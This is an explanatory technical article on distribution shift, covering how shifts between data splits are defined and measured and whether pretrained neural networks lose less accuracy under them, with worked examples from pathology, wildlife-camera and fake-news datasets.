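# Pretraining and robustness to distribution shift: how shift between data splits is measured and whether pretrained neural networks withstand it better

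## Distribution shift, pretraining and what it means to shift less

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Neural networks often lose accuracy under such a shift, sometimes a great deal. One common remedy is pretraining, which means training the network on a large general dataset before training it on the target task. Pretrained networks are widely thought to "shift less" than networks trained on the task data alone, but that phrase is vague and can mean at least three different things.

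To detect tumours, laboratories stain and scan thin slices of tissue. Each hospital has its own stains and scanners, so slides from one may look pink and those from another purple. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, includes about 450,000 small image patches from five Dutch hospitals. The network predicts whether the central region of each patch contains tumour. It does in half of the patches, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

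Anyone who builds such a classifier divides the data into three splits: a training split to fit the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), a validation split to choose settings such as how long to train, and a test split used only to judge the result. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, validated on a fourth and tested on a fifth, which they picked because its slides looked the most unusual. They also kept some patches from the three training hospitals out of training. These patches are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data. The patches from the fourth and fifth hospitals are out-of-distribution, or OOD.

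The network reached 93.2% accuracy on the held-back patches, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The accuracy gap, meaning in-distribution accuracy minus OOD accuracy, was 22.9 points at the fifth hospital. To check whether that hospital's slides were simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that much of the loss came from unfamiliarity with the hospital's slides. The results were noisy, though, with a standard deviation of about six points in test accuracy across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

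### Kinds of shift

Write x for an input, y for its label, p for the distribution behind the training data and q for the one behind the test data. A distribution shift means that p(x, y) ≠ q(x, y). The joint distribution factors in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y),

and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays put.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, p(x) ≠ q(x), but the distribution of labels given an input stays the same, p(y|x) = q(y|x). Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, give an example: when two different scanners digitise the same tissue slides, the colours differ but the tissue and the diagnosis do not.

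In label shift, the class frequencies change, p(y) ≠ q(y), while each class looks as it did before, p(x|y) = q(x|y). Jahanifar and colleagues describe a detector of dividing cells that is trained on image tiles full of them and then run on whole slides, where such cells are rare. Suppose that some visual sign appears in 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones. If half of all patches contain tumour, a patch with the sign has a 90% chance of being tumour. If only 1% contain tumour, the chance is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, so the best guess changes from tumour to normal even though the sign is as common in each class as before.

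In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x). For example, two pathologists may label the same cell differently. Concept shift can also occur without a difference of opinion. Jahanifar and colleagues point out that patients with identical measurements may survive for different lengths of time because two hospitals treat them differently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in what the labels mean. In the extreme case, the test data swap the two labels, so a classifier that was right 90% of the time is now right 10% of the time, and better features cannot help.

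Real shifts usually combine several changes. A new hospital may have a different scanner, sicker patients and stricter pathologists. Koh and colleagues removed one source of shift by balancing the classes in every split. Koyun (2026) separated two others in *PRISM*, a benchmark of pathology models. One set of experiments moved classifiers between the five Dutch hospitals under a single definition of tumour. Another moved them between datasets that differed in tissue, hospital and definition of the positive class. Across the hospitals, more labelled training data generally made the classifiers' predicted probabilities more reliable. When the label definition changed too, more data often made them less reliable. Both experiments count as "OOD evaluation", so that term alone gives little indication of what went wrong.

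The distinction between in-support and out-of-support shifts matters more for pretraining. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, call a shift in-support if every input from the new distribution could reasonably have come from the old one, and out-of-support otherwise. In their examples, which use photographs of cats and dogs, the shift is out-of-support if all the training photographs show daylight and the test photographs show night. The shift is in-support if 90% of the training cats are indoors, 90% of the training dogs are outdoors, and the test data reverse those proportions, because the training data already include some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A network may still fail badly on this second shift if it relies on the background, whose link to the label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training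 data but not in general.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one hospital mostly screens healthy people and another sees many cancers. A network trained on slides from both could classify many of them correctly by telling pink stains from purple ones. Reversing the two hospitals' cancer rates would be an in-support shift, while adding a third hospital with an unfamiliar stain would be an out-of-support shift.

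### Features, pretraining and ways of adapting a model

An image classifier typically has two parts. The larger part, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers, called the network's features or its representation of the image. A final layer turns those numbers into a score for each class. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, used ResNet18, a small image network, on slides from two of the Dutch hospitals. Its encoder reduces each patch to 512 numbers, and its last layer is linear, so the output is a weighted sum of them. Two patches with nearly the same 512 numbers therefore get nearly the same output, however different they look to a person.

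Pizzochero and Ratti trained their network from scratch, with random initial weights and only the hospital slides as training data. A pretrained network starts with weights already learned from a general dataset of images, text or other data. There are three main ways to use a pretrained network.

- Fine-tuning continues the training on the task data. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, the encoder's included.
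- Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its features. This is cheap. Koyun needed about 15 hours of graphics-processor time to compute the features of eight pretrained models, and could then run 864 linear probes in under half an hour on one ordinary processor.
- Zero-shot use involves no training on the task at all. With a model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text, the user describes the classes in words and the model picks the description that best matches the image.

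According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, full fine-tuning typically gives the highest in-distribution accuracy of the three methods. The methods produce different models from the same pretrained weights, so a result about "the pretrained model" means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

Pretraining also makes the term "out-of-distribution" ambiguous, because there are two or more training distributions. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the term separately for each stage of training. A purple slide may be unfamiliar relative to the task data but ordinary relative to the pretraining data. Comparisons between pretrained and from-scratch networks normally use the task data as the reference, since that is the only training set both networks share and the pretraining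 data are often secret or poorly documented.

### The shift is in the data, the effect is in the model

Distribution shift is a difference between datasets. When someone moves a model to a new hospital, the model's weights stay the same, and the distance between the old and new images doesn't depend on which network is run on them. Networks differ in how much their performance drops.

Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, show that the same shift can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. They trained small networks on slides from one scanner and tested them on slides from another. One network's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.2%. When they trained the same architecture again while randomly altering the colours of the training images, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 80.2%. The test slides and the change of scanner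 were the same in both cases, and neither network was pretrained.

Koh and colleagues found several real shifts that barely lowered the accuracy of standard models, including shifts between categories of product reviews and between locations of driving scenes. They left these out of the benchmark, which is reasonable for a benchmark but means that its datasets overstate how much a typical shift lowers accuracy.

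Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to fool a model, often so slightly that a person would not notice. The attacker usually searches for a change that makes one particular network fail, so the altered data depend on the model, unlike data from a new scanner. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, class adversarial examples as synthetic shifts and note that they are of interest for security. Across 204 image models, they found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

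### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who reports that pretrained models shift less may mean any of these:

- (a) the network's features differ less between the splits;
- (b) its accuracy falls less from one split to the other;
- (c) its OOD accuracy is higher than that of other models with the same in-distribution accuracy.

Accuracy can stay the same when the features move a long way, and it can collapse when they barely move. Suppose a network has two features, z₁ and z₂, and its last layer predicts a tumour whenever z₁ is above zero. If a new scanner adds 10 to z₂ in every image, the features move far but no prediction changes. If tumour patches used to have z₁ = 0.5 and the scanner instead subtracts 1 from z₁, the features move much less, but the network misses every tumour. In general, when the features move by a vector δ, the score of a linear layer with weights w changes by w·δ,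 so only movement along w affects the score.

Results from larger networks partly support this. Stacke and colleagues measured representation shift, a distance between the distributions of a network's features on two datasets. Accuracy tended to be lower where the distance was larger, but the link was not one-to-one. Pizzochero and Ratti measured how far each patch's features lay from those of the nearest training patches, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the nearest thousand, the median distance for correctly classified patches was 0.18 at the training hospital and 0.19 at the other one. Misclassified patches at the second hospital lay roughly twice as far away. The chance that the network scored a random tumour patch above a random normal patch fell from 0.98 at the training hospital to 0.94 at the second.

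Pretraining also does not guarantee features that are independent of the hospital an image came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten existing models pretrained on pathology images. A linear classifier using one model's features predicted the medical centre correctly 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83% of the time. The study did not include networks trained from scratch, so it does not show whether pretraining increased or reduced the features' dependence on the medical centre.

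Claims (b) and (c) are easier to confuse, since both concern accuracy. Suppose that, on some shift, networks trained from scratch with 70% in-distribution accuracy get 45% OOD, those with 80% get 60%, and those with 90% get 75%. Here is one such network beside two imaginary pretrained ones.

| Network | In-distribution | OOD | Accuracy gap | Usual OOD accuracy from scratch at the same in-distribution accuracy |
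|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60% |
| Pretrained, first | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 75% |
| Pretrained, second | 70% | 48% | 22 points | 45% |

The first pretrained network loses less accuracy at the new hospital than the from-scratch network, but a from-scratch network with the same in-distribution accuracy would have done just as well, so its advantage comes from its in-distribution accuracy. The second pretrained network loses more than the from-scratch network and is the least accurate of the three at the new hospital. It still scores three points higher there than from-scratch networks with the same in-distribution accuracy, an excess that Taori and colleagues call effective robustness.

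A model can have a small accuracy gap and still perform badly. A classifier that flips a coin scores 50% on both test sets, so it has no gap at all. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) accepts that a model which does badly on both sets still counts as robust. In a less extreme example from Taori and colleagues, one model drops from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, but a hospital should probably choose the second because it is more accurate on both sets.

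It is not always clear which claim a published result supports. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared language models on judging how similar two sentences are. An LSTM, an older kind of network, lost over 35% of its performance on unfamiliar text, while the pretrained model RoBERTa improved slightly. This is strong evidence that RoBERTa loses less performance on this task, but the study did not compare models with equal in-distribution accuracy.

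In radiology, *nnFoundation* (2026) reports gains from pretraining for networks that outline structures in 3D scans. Scores are in Dice points, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a 100-point scale. A network trained from scratch scored 70.4 points OOD, keeping 87.4% of its in-distribution score. Pretraining added 4.5 points OOD and raised the share kept by 1.4%. These figures imply in-distribution scores of about 80.5 without pretraining and 84 with it, so most of the pretrained network's OOD advantage may come from being nearly four points better before any shift.

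## How to build train, validation and test splits

A model's measured robustness depends partly on how the data is split. A careless split can leave copies of test examples in the training set, or test for a change that never happens in practice. A sound procedure is to remove duplicates first, decide which change the test should represent, and then split the data by the variable that defines it, such as hospital, camera, topic or year. This should produce two test sets, one in-distribution and one OOD, because the accuracy gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on each.

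### Duplicates

If the same example appears twice in a dataset, one copy may land in the training set and the other in the test set, and the model can then get the test copy right from memory. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, counted such copies in ISOT, a widely used collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. Under a random split without any cleaning, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training set. Deduplication has to come before the split, because cleaning each split separately afterwards would miss an article that occurs once in each.

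Verma found that removing duplicates from ISOT lowered a linear classifier's F1 only slightly, from 0.9935 to 0.9865. F1 combines precision (the share of articles flagged as fake that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the model flags). A model that scores about 0.99 without duplicates has little to gain from memorizing them, so they could inflate the score more on a harder task. Verma removed only exact copies, so 19.4% is a lower bound on the overlap.

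Near-copies are harder to spot than exact copies. Wildlife cameras take photographs in short bursts, and two frames from one burst may be almost identical, so Koh and colleagues put each burst entirely in one split. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found a similar problem in Rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned to different angles. The usual version turns the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so each test digit also appears in training at another angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used different digits for each angle to avoid this.

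The Dutch tumour data have a milder form of this problem. The held-back patches on which the network scored 93.2% come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so accuracy on new slides from the same three hospitals could be lower. Koh and colleagues use these patches only for validation and provide no in-distribution test set, because in practice a slide would not have labels for only a random sample of its patches.

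### What a random split can show

A random split shuffles the examples and divides them into training, validation and test sets. These sets then come from the same distribution, so the test score estimates how well the model will do on more data of the same kind. It doesn't estimate how well the model will do on data from a new source, such as a hospital that isn't in the dataset.

A random split can also be unlucky, especially when a dataset is small or has a few extreme values. Ghosh, Karmakar and colleagues (2022), in *MDAS*, propose a check that requires no model, the Mahalanobis Distribution Alignment Score. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a mean in units of the data's own spread, allowing for correlations between variables. The score takes the average squared distance of the training examples from the test mean, takes the average squared distance of the test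 examples from the training mean, and averages the two. For large samples it is approximately

Λ ≈ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ [tr(Σ⁻¹Σ₁) + tr(Σ⁻¹Σ₂)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, Σ is the pooled covariance matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the means differ. The second is about p, the number of variables, when the two sets have the same covariance. A well-matched split therefore scores about p and not 0. With one variable of variance 1 and means half a unit apart, the score is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

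Ghosh and colleagues judge whether a score is unusually high by pooling the data, splitting them at random many times in the same proportions, and counting how often a random split scores at least as high, which gives a p-value. They tested this on data from 4,177 abalone, a kind of shellfish, using a regression that predicts the number of rings in the shell from three measurements of its size. With four variables in total, a matched split should score about 4. One random split scored 3.91, with a p-value of 0.27, and another scored 4.83, with a p-value of 0.005. The regression's error rose from 1.87 in training to 2.06 in testing on the first split, and from 1.84 to 2.31 on the second, so the same model looked worse on the second split.

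At the usual 5% threshold, the test rejects about one random split in twenty, so a rejection may be due to bad luck rather than a mistake. The simplest remedy is to average results over several splits. A split by hospital or year should fail the test, because it is meant to make the sets differ. The score compares only means and covariances, assumes that both sets share one covariance structure, and becomes unstable when there are many variables. It suits a table with a few columns much better than raw images.

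### Splitting by group

A test split should hold out whatever the model will need to generalize to. Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, trained networks to predict airflow around airfoils (cross-sections of wings), using data with many samples of each airfoil at different speeds and angles. They wanted to test the networks on new shapes, so they put all the samples of an airfoil into the same split. With a random split, the networks would have seen every test airfoil during training under some other condition, and the test would have measured interpolation between conditions. A random split would suit an engineer who only needs predictions at new speeds for airfoils already in the data.

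Data is also commonly split by time. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) predict flight delays by training on 2016–2022, validating on 2023 and testing on 2024. For a web-search task, they split by query, so that no query appears in both validation and test. The validation and test sets each hold about 600,000 query–document pairs, but only 895 and 860 queries respectively. The query counts indicate the precision of the results better than the pair counts do, because documents for the same query resemble one another.

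Measuring the effect of a shift requires comparing the OOD score with an in-distribution score, which usually comes from held-out data from the training groups. Koh and colleagues note that this comparison mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the two test sets. In their wheat-detection data, the training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where they grow more densely, so if the test fields were denser, a model would do worse on them even if it had trained on images from North America. A cleaner comparison keeps the test set fixed and adds some data from the test groups to training, as Koh and colleagues did when they moved one slide from the fifth hospital. However, labelled data from the test groups are often scarce.

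### The iWildCam split

iWildCam, another dataset in the collection by Koh and colleagues, is a good model to copy. It has 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, and the task is to name the animal or recognise that the frame is empty, with 182 classes in all. Cameras differ in background, lighting, angle and local species, and ecologists often want to use a model on cameras that they have only just installed. There are five splits:

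| Split | Photographs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 | 243 cameras |
| In-distribution validation | 7,314 | training cameras, other days |
| In-distribution test | 8,154 | training cameras, other days again |
| OOD validation | 14,961 | 32 other cameras |
| OOD test | 42,791 | 48 other cameras |

Koh and colleagues first set aside two random groups of cameras for OOD validation and testing. They then divided the remaining photographs by date. Some cameras had so few dates that none of their photographs landed in training. The test set meant for familiar cameras would then have included unfamiliar ones, so Koh and colleagues moved those cameras to the training split. Finally, they dropped test photographs of any species missing from training.

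Because the cameras were assigned to splits at random, the familiar and unfamiliar ones should be about equally difficult, and the gap between the two test sets should mostly reflect unfamiliarity. Koh and colleagues took a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on the training split. Its macro F1 score fell from 47.0 on the in-distribution test to 31.0 on the OOD test. Macro F1 averages F1 over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. Accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

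Even 48 cameras are a small sample. The same network scored 37.4 on the OOD validation cameras, 6.4 points higher than on the OOD test cameras, although both groups were chosen at random. Part of that difference comes from which species and how many empty frames each group happened to contain. A two- or three-point gap between two models on one set of unseen cameras may therefore not hold on another set.

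### Choosing the validation set

Researchers use the validation set to choose the learning rate, the stopping point and sometimes the architecture before testing a model. If the validation data comes from the same groups as the training data, a model that relies on a quirk of those groups will do well on it, just as a robust model will. Validation data from other groups can distinguish the two, but whoever builds the set must already know what kind of change to expect.

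Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed for models that must work on an unseen domain, such as a new hospital or a new style of picture. It includes three ways to choose a model.

- Training-domain validation holds back part of each training domain. It assumes that the test domain resembles them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains the model several times, each time without one of the training domains, and averages its accuracy on the missing ones. It assumes that the test domain is one more draw from the same pool of domains.
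- Oracle validation uses labelled data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as valid benchmarking. They include it with strict limits: 20 looks at the test domain per algorithm and no early stopping.

On DomainBed's datasets, in-distribution validation led to higher OOD accuracy than OOD validation. Koh and colleagues found that OOD validation did as well or slightly better on their own datasets. The difference was largest on the tumour data, where tuning on the fourth hospital gave 70.3% accuracy at the fifth, compared with 65.8% for tuning on the three training hospitals, although the standard deviations were five to six points. Tuning on the fourth hospital also lowered in-distribution accuracy from 98.7% to 93.2%. OOD validation raised OOD accuracy by 1.2 points on iWildCam and did not raise it on product reviews or code completion.

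Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement. DomainBed's datasets have only a few domains, which can be as different as cartoons and photographs, so performance on one held-out domain may be a poor predictor of performance on another. Performance on a validation set of 32 cameras is a much better predictor of performance on 48 other cameras.

Newer results are also divided. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes and found that in-distribution validation was usually better for model selection than OOD validation. However, its OOD validation set held only one unseen combination, which may be too few. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), in-distribution validation missed the best setting for at least one OOD test set in five of six searches. In the search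 on polyp images, however, the chosen learning rate still had the best average over the three OOD sets, and its losses on individual sets were below the study's threshold for a meaningful difference.

The strongest evidence for validating on out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from large tabular datasets. Rubachev and colleagues trained models on eight tasks with between 10,000 and about ten million examples. When they tuned simple neural networks on in-distribution validation data, adding training examples beyond roughly a million improved in-distribution results but worsened OOD results on several tasks. When they tuned on OOD validation data, OOD results generally held steady or improved. They also tested pretrained tabular models, which read the training table as context instead of updating their weights. These models have no built-in validation step, so users commonly add the validation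 rows to the context. Adding OOD validation rows raised OOD performance, but under stronger shifts it still fell as the training table grew.

In-distribution validation remains common partly because it is easy to defend. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses it to avoid leaking test information, but acknowledges that it may not be the best guide. According to *HAROOD* (2025), most studies of activity recognition from wearable sensors use it too. If there are enough groups to set some aside, an OOD validation set like iWildCam's seems better, provided its groups are separate from the test groups. A comparison of pretrained and from-scratch networks should use the same validation rule for both, since different rules may explain the difference in results.

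### A worked case: the ISOT audit

Verma's audit of ISOT shows how much the choice of split can change a conclusion. The real articles all come from Reuters and the fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier can succeed by recognising house style. The two classes also share no subject labels, and a classifier that saw only the subject label scored an F1 of 1. Verma removed the subject labels, the name "Reuters" and the duplicates, which left 38,826 articles.

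Verma then compared two classifiers on the same articles and splits. One was a linear model that uses the frequencies of words and word pairs. The other was DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with about 66 million weights, which Verma fine-tuned. Verma used a random split and a topic-disjoint split. In the topic-disjoint split, the training set contained real articles about politics and fake articles on three subjects, while the test set contained real articles about world news and fake articles on three other subjects. The validation articles came from the training subjects.

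In the topic-disjoint test set, 11.9% of the articles were fake, compared with 46.1% in the random test set. Because F1 depends on this share, Verma also computed a prior-matched F1 by randomly discarding real articles from the topic-disjoint set until 46.1% of the remaining articles were fake. Average precision, in the last row below, measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, regardless of the cut-off it uses.

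| | Linear, random split | DistilBERT, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation F1 | 0.9924 | 0.9992 | 0.9928 | 0.9995 |
| Test F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 | 0.8067 | 0.2592 |
| Prior-matched test F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 | 0.9427 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |

DistilBERT beats the linear model on the random split but does much worse on new topics, where its average precision drops by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the linear model. Its precision of 0.149 and recall of 0.999 imply that it flagged about 80% of the test articles as fake. A better cut-off would have raised its F1 to 0.80, so poor calibration explains much of its low F1, but the linear model would still have been ahead at 0.89. Across five random seeds, DistilBERT's best average precision on new topics was 0.923, still below the linear model's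 0.948.

The validation score did not reveal the problem. DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995, slightly higher than on the random split, and anyone using validation F1 to choose between the two classifiers would have picked the wrong one. An out-of-distribution validation set might have exposed the problem, but the training data included only one subject of real news, so there was no second one to hold out.

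A split by date would also have missed it. When Verma trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones, DistilBERT scored 0.992 and the linear model 0.977, presumably because the outlets' house styles hardly changed over the period. No split of ISOT can test for a change that ISOT does not contain. Verma also trained both classifiers on the whole corpus and tested them on LIAR, a separate set of short political statements. The linear model scored a random false statement above a random true one 56% of the time and DistilBERT 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415, so length may explain some of that failure.

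The audit cannot establish whether pretraining harms robustness, because DistilBERT and the linear model differ in more than pretraining. They also differ in architecture, size, how they represent text and whether they see punctuation, and any of these differences could have made DistilBERT more dependent on house style. Isolating the effect of pretraining would require training a second DistilBERT from random weights on the same articles.

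## How to measure the distance between two splits

Splitting by hospital or year guarantees that the test data come from a new source, but the new source may look almost the same as the old one. Measuring the difference takes four steps:

1. Choose an encoder and keep it fixed.
2. Run it on both splits, so that every image or text becomes a list of features.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of features.
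4. Compute the same distance between random halves of the training data, and compare the two results.

The first two steps are unnecessary for a table with a few columns. Images need them because moving a photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of its pixel values but not its content. A study should use the same encoder for every split and every model, because if each network supplied its own features, the distance would depend on the network as well as the data.

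The fourth step is necessary because the distance between two finite samples is almost never zero. *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (Milbich, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) measured a Fréchet distance (defined below) on standard image collections. In a collection of bird photographs, the usual training and test sets, which share no species, were 52.6 apart, while random sets with the same species in both were 4.9 apart. For car photographs the distances were 8.6 and 2.3, so a test set of only new car models was not much further from the training set than a random sample would be.

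The random halves should be the same size as the real splits, because small samples inflate some distances. If the data are grouped, each half should consist of whole groups. Random halves of the iWildCam photographs, for example, would share bursts from the same camera, which would make the reference distance too small. Two random groups of training cameras make a better reference, because any two groups of cameras differ somewhat, and the test cameras may differ from the training cameras no more than that.

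### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

The simplest approach compares one feature at a time. For any value t, let F_p(t) be the share of training examples whose feature is at or below t, and F_q(t) the same share of test examples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference between the two:

Z = sup_t |F_p(t) − F_q(t)|.

If 80% of training patches and 50% of test patches have a value below 2, then Z is at least 0.3. The KS test converts Z into a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if both sets come from the same distribution.

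An encoder with 512 features requires 512 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 26 would reject by chance even with no shift. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0001, and reports a shift only if the smallest p-value falls below that. This rule is cautious and can miss small shifts.

KS tests on individual features also miss changes in how features relate to each other. Suppose two features are always both high or both low in the training data, but in the test data one is high whenever the other is low. Each feature's distribution can still be identical in both splits, which leaves the tests no difference to detect.

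### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It relies on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two examples are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/σ), equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the squared distance as

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)],

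where x and x′ are independent training examples, z and z′ are independent test examples, and E is the average. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the training set, 0.5 within the test set and 0.4 between them, then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.3. If both sets come from one distribution, all three averages are equal in the long run and MMD² is 0.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Other kernels are less sensitive. For example, Gretton and colleagues point out that a degree-two polynomial kernel can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. As with the Mahalanobis score, the p-value comes from randomly re-splitting the pooled data. The standard estimate compares every pair of examples, so doubling the data quadruples the computation.

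MMD's practical weakness is its dependence on σ, the kernel's bandwidth. A tiny σ makes all examples look different from one another, while a huge one makes them all look alike. A common default is the median distance between examples, but no setting stops MMD from becoming less sensitive to a shift as more unaffected dimensions are added. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) compares two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate, then adds coordinates in which they don't differ. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting the difference, fell at every bandwidth tried. The median was the best bandwidth for these distributions but not for distributions of another shape. A shift confined to a few of an encoder's 2,048 features may therefore go undetected, which is a reason to reduce the number of features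 first.

### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarises each split by the mean m and covariance matrix S of its features:

d² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½),

where Tr again sums the diagonal entries. For a single feature with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². If the means are 0 and 1 and the standard deviations 1 and 2, then d² = 1 + 1 = 2, half of it from the change in the mean and half from the change in spread. Published "Fréchet distances" are usually this squared value. The best-known version, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, uses the features of an image network called Inception. Milbich and colleagues used a ResNet-50 instead.

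The formula is exact for bell-shaped distributions but can be badly wrong for others. For example, a feature that is −1 in half of the images and +1 in the rest has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same as a standard bell curve, so the formula gives a Fréchet distance of zero between two different distributions.

It also needs a lot of data, since the covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries. Its scale is arbitrary too. Doubling an encoder's features would quadruple d², so distances measured with different encoders can't be compared.

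No single measure is the most sensitive to every kind of shift. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) tested several on samples of a few hundred music and audio clips. MMD with the median bandwidth detected a small change in the mean in all 20 trials, while the Fréchet distance detected it in 5 to 20, depending on the encoder. But the same MMD test never detected the loss of a whole cluster of examples when removing it barely moved the rest of the distribution.

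### Domain classifiers and the proxy A-distance

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell which split an example came from. One takes equal numbers of examples from the two splits, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its error e on the rest. The proxy A-distance is

d_A = 2(1 − 2e).

A classifier that guesses at random has e = 0.5 and gives a distance of 0, while a perfect one has e = 0 and gives 2. One that is right 75% of the time has e = 0.25 and gives 2(1 − 2 × 0.25) = 1. Measuring e on held-out examples is essential, because a flexible classifier could memorise its training examples and appear to separate even two random halves.

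The formula comes from the A-distance. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, defines this as twice the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any region in a chosen collection. Suppose the region is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to the test split. If it contains 75% of test images and 25% of training images, the difference is 0.5 and the distance is 1. The classifier is wrong about 25% of each group, so e = 0.25 and the formula also gives 1.

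One advantage of a domain classifier is that people can inspect what it found, because the test images it classifies most confidently are those least like the training data. But the distance it gives depends on the type of classifier. A linear classifier may miss a difference that a deep network finds easily. A powerful classifier may detect a trivial sign, such as a scanner's mark in the corner of every image, and give the maximum distance of 2 for slides that are otherwise identical, so two shifts of very different severity can get the same score.

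### The Ben-David bound, and why a small distance can be misleading

Distance matters to a classifier partly because of a theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier h in a class H, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features,

ε_q(h) ≤ ε_p(h) + ½ d(p, q) + λ.

Here ε_q(h) is the classifier's error on the test distribution and ε_p(h) its error on the training distribution. The term ½ d(p, q) is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on training data and how often it disagrees on test data. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in H achieves. If ε_p(h) is 5%, ½ d(p, q) is 10% and λ is 4%, the test error can't exceed 19%.

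The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the test data, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than on the training data, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Even when d is small, the other two terms can be large. The first paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gives an example of a large ε_p. They trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in the *Wall Street Journal*, tested it on biomedical abstracts, and tried three sets of features. The first was the original set of about three million features. The second was a random projection of these into 200 arbitrary combinations. The third was 200 combinations chosen by structural correspondence learning to behave alike in both kinds of text.

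| Features | Proxy A-distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The last two sets have almost the same distance, but one has more than twice the error of the other. The random projection blurred the difference between newspapers and abstracts, but also between nouns and verbs, so the program already did poorly on its training text.

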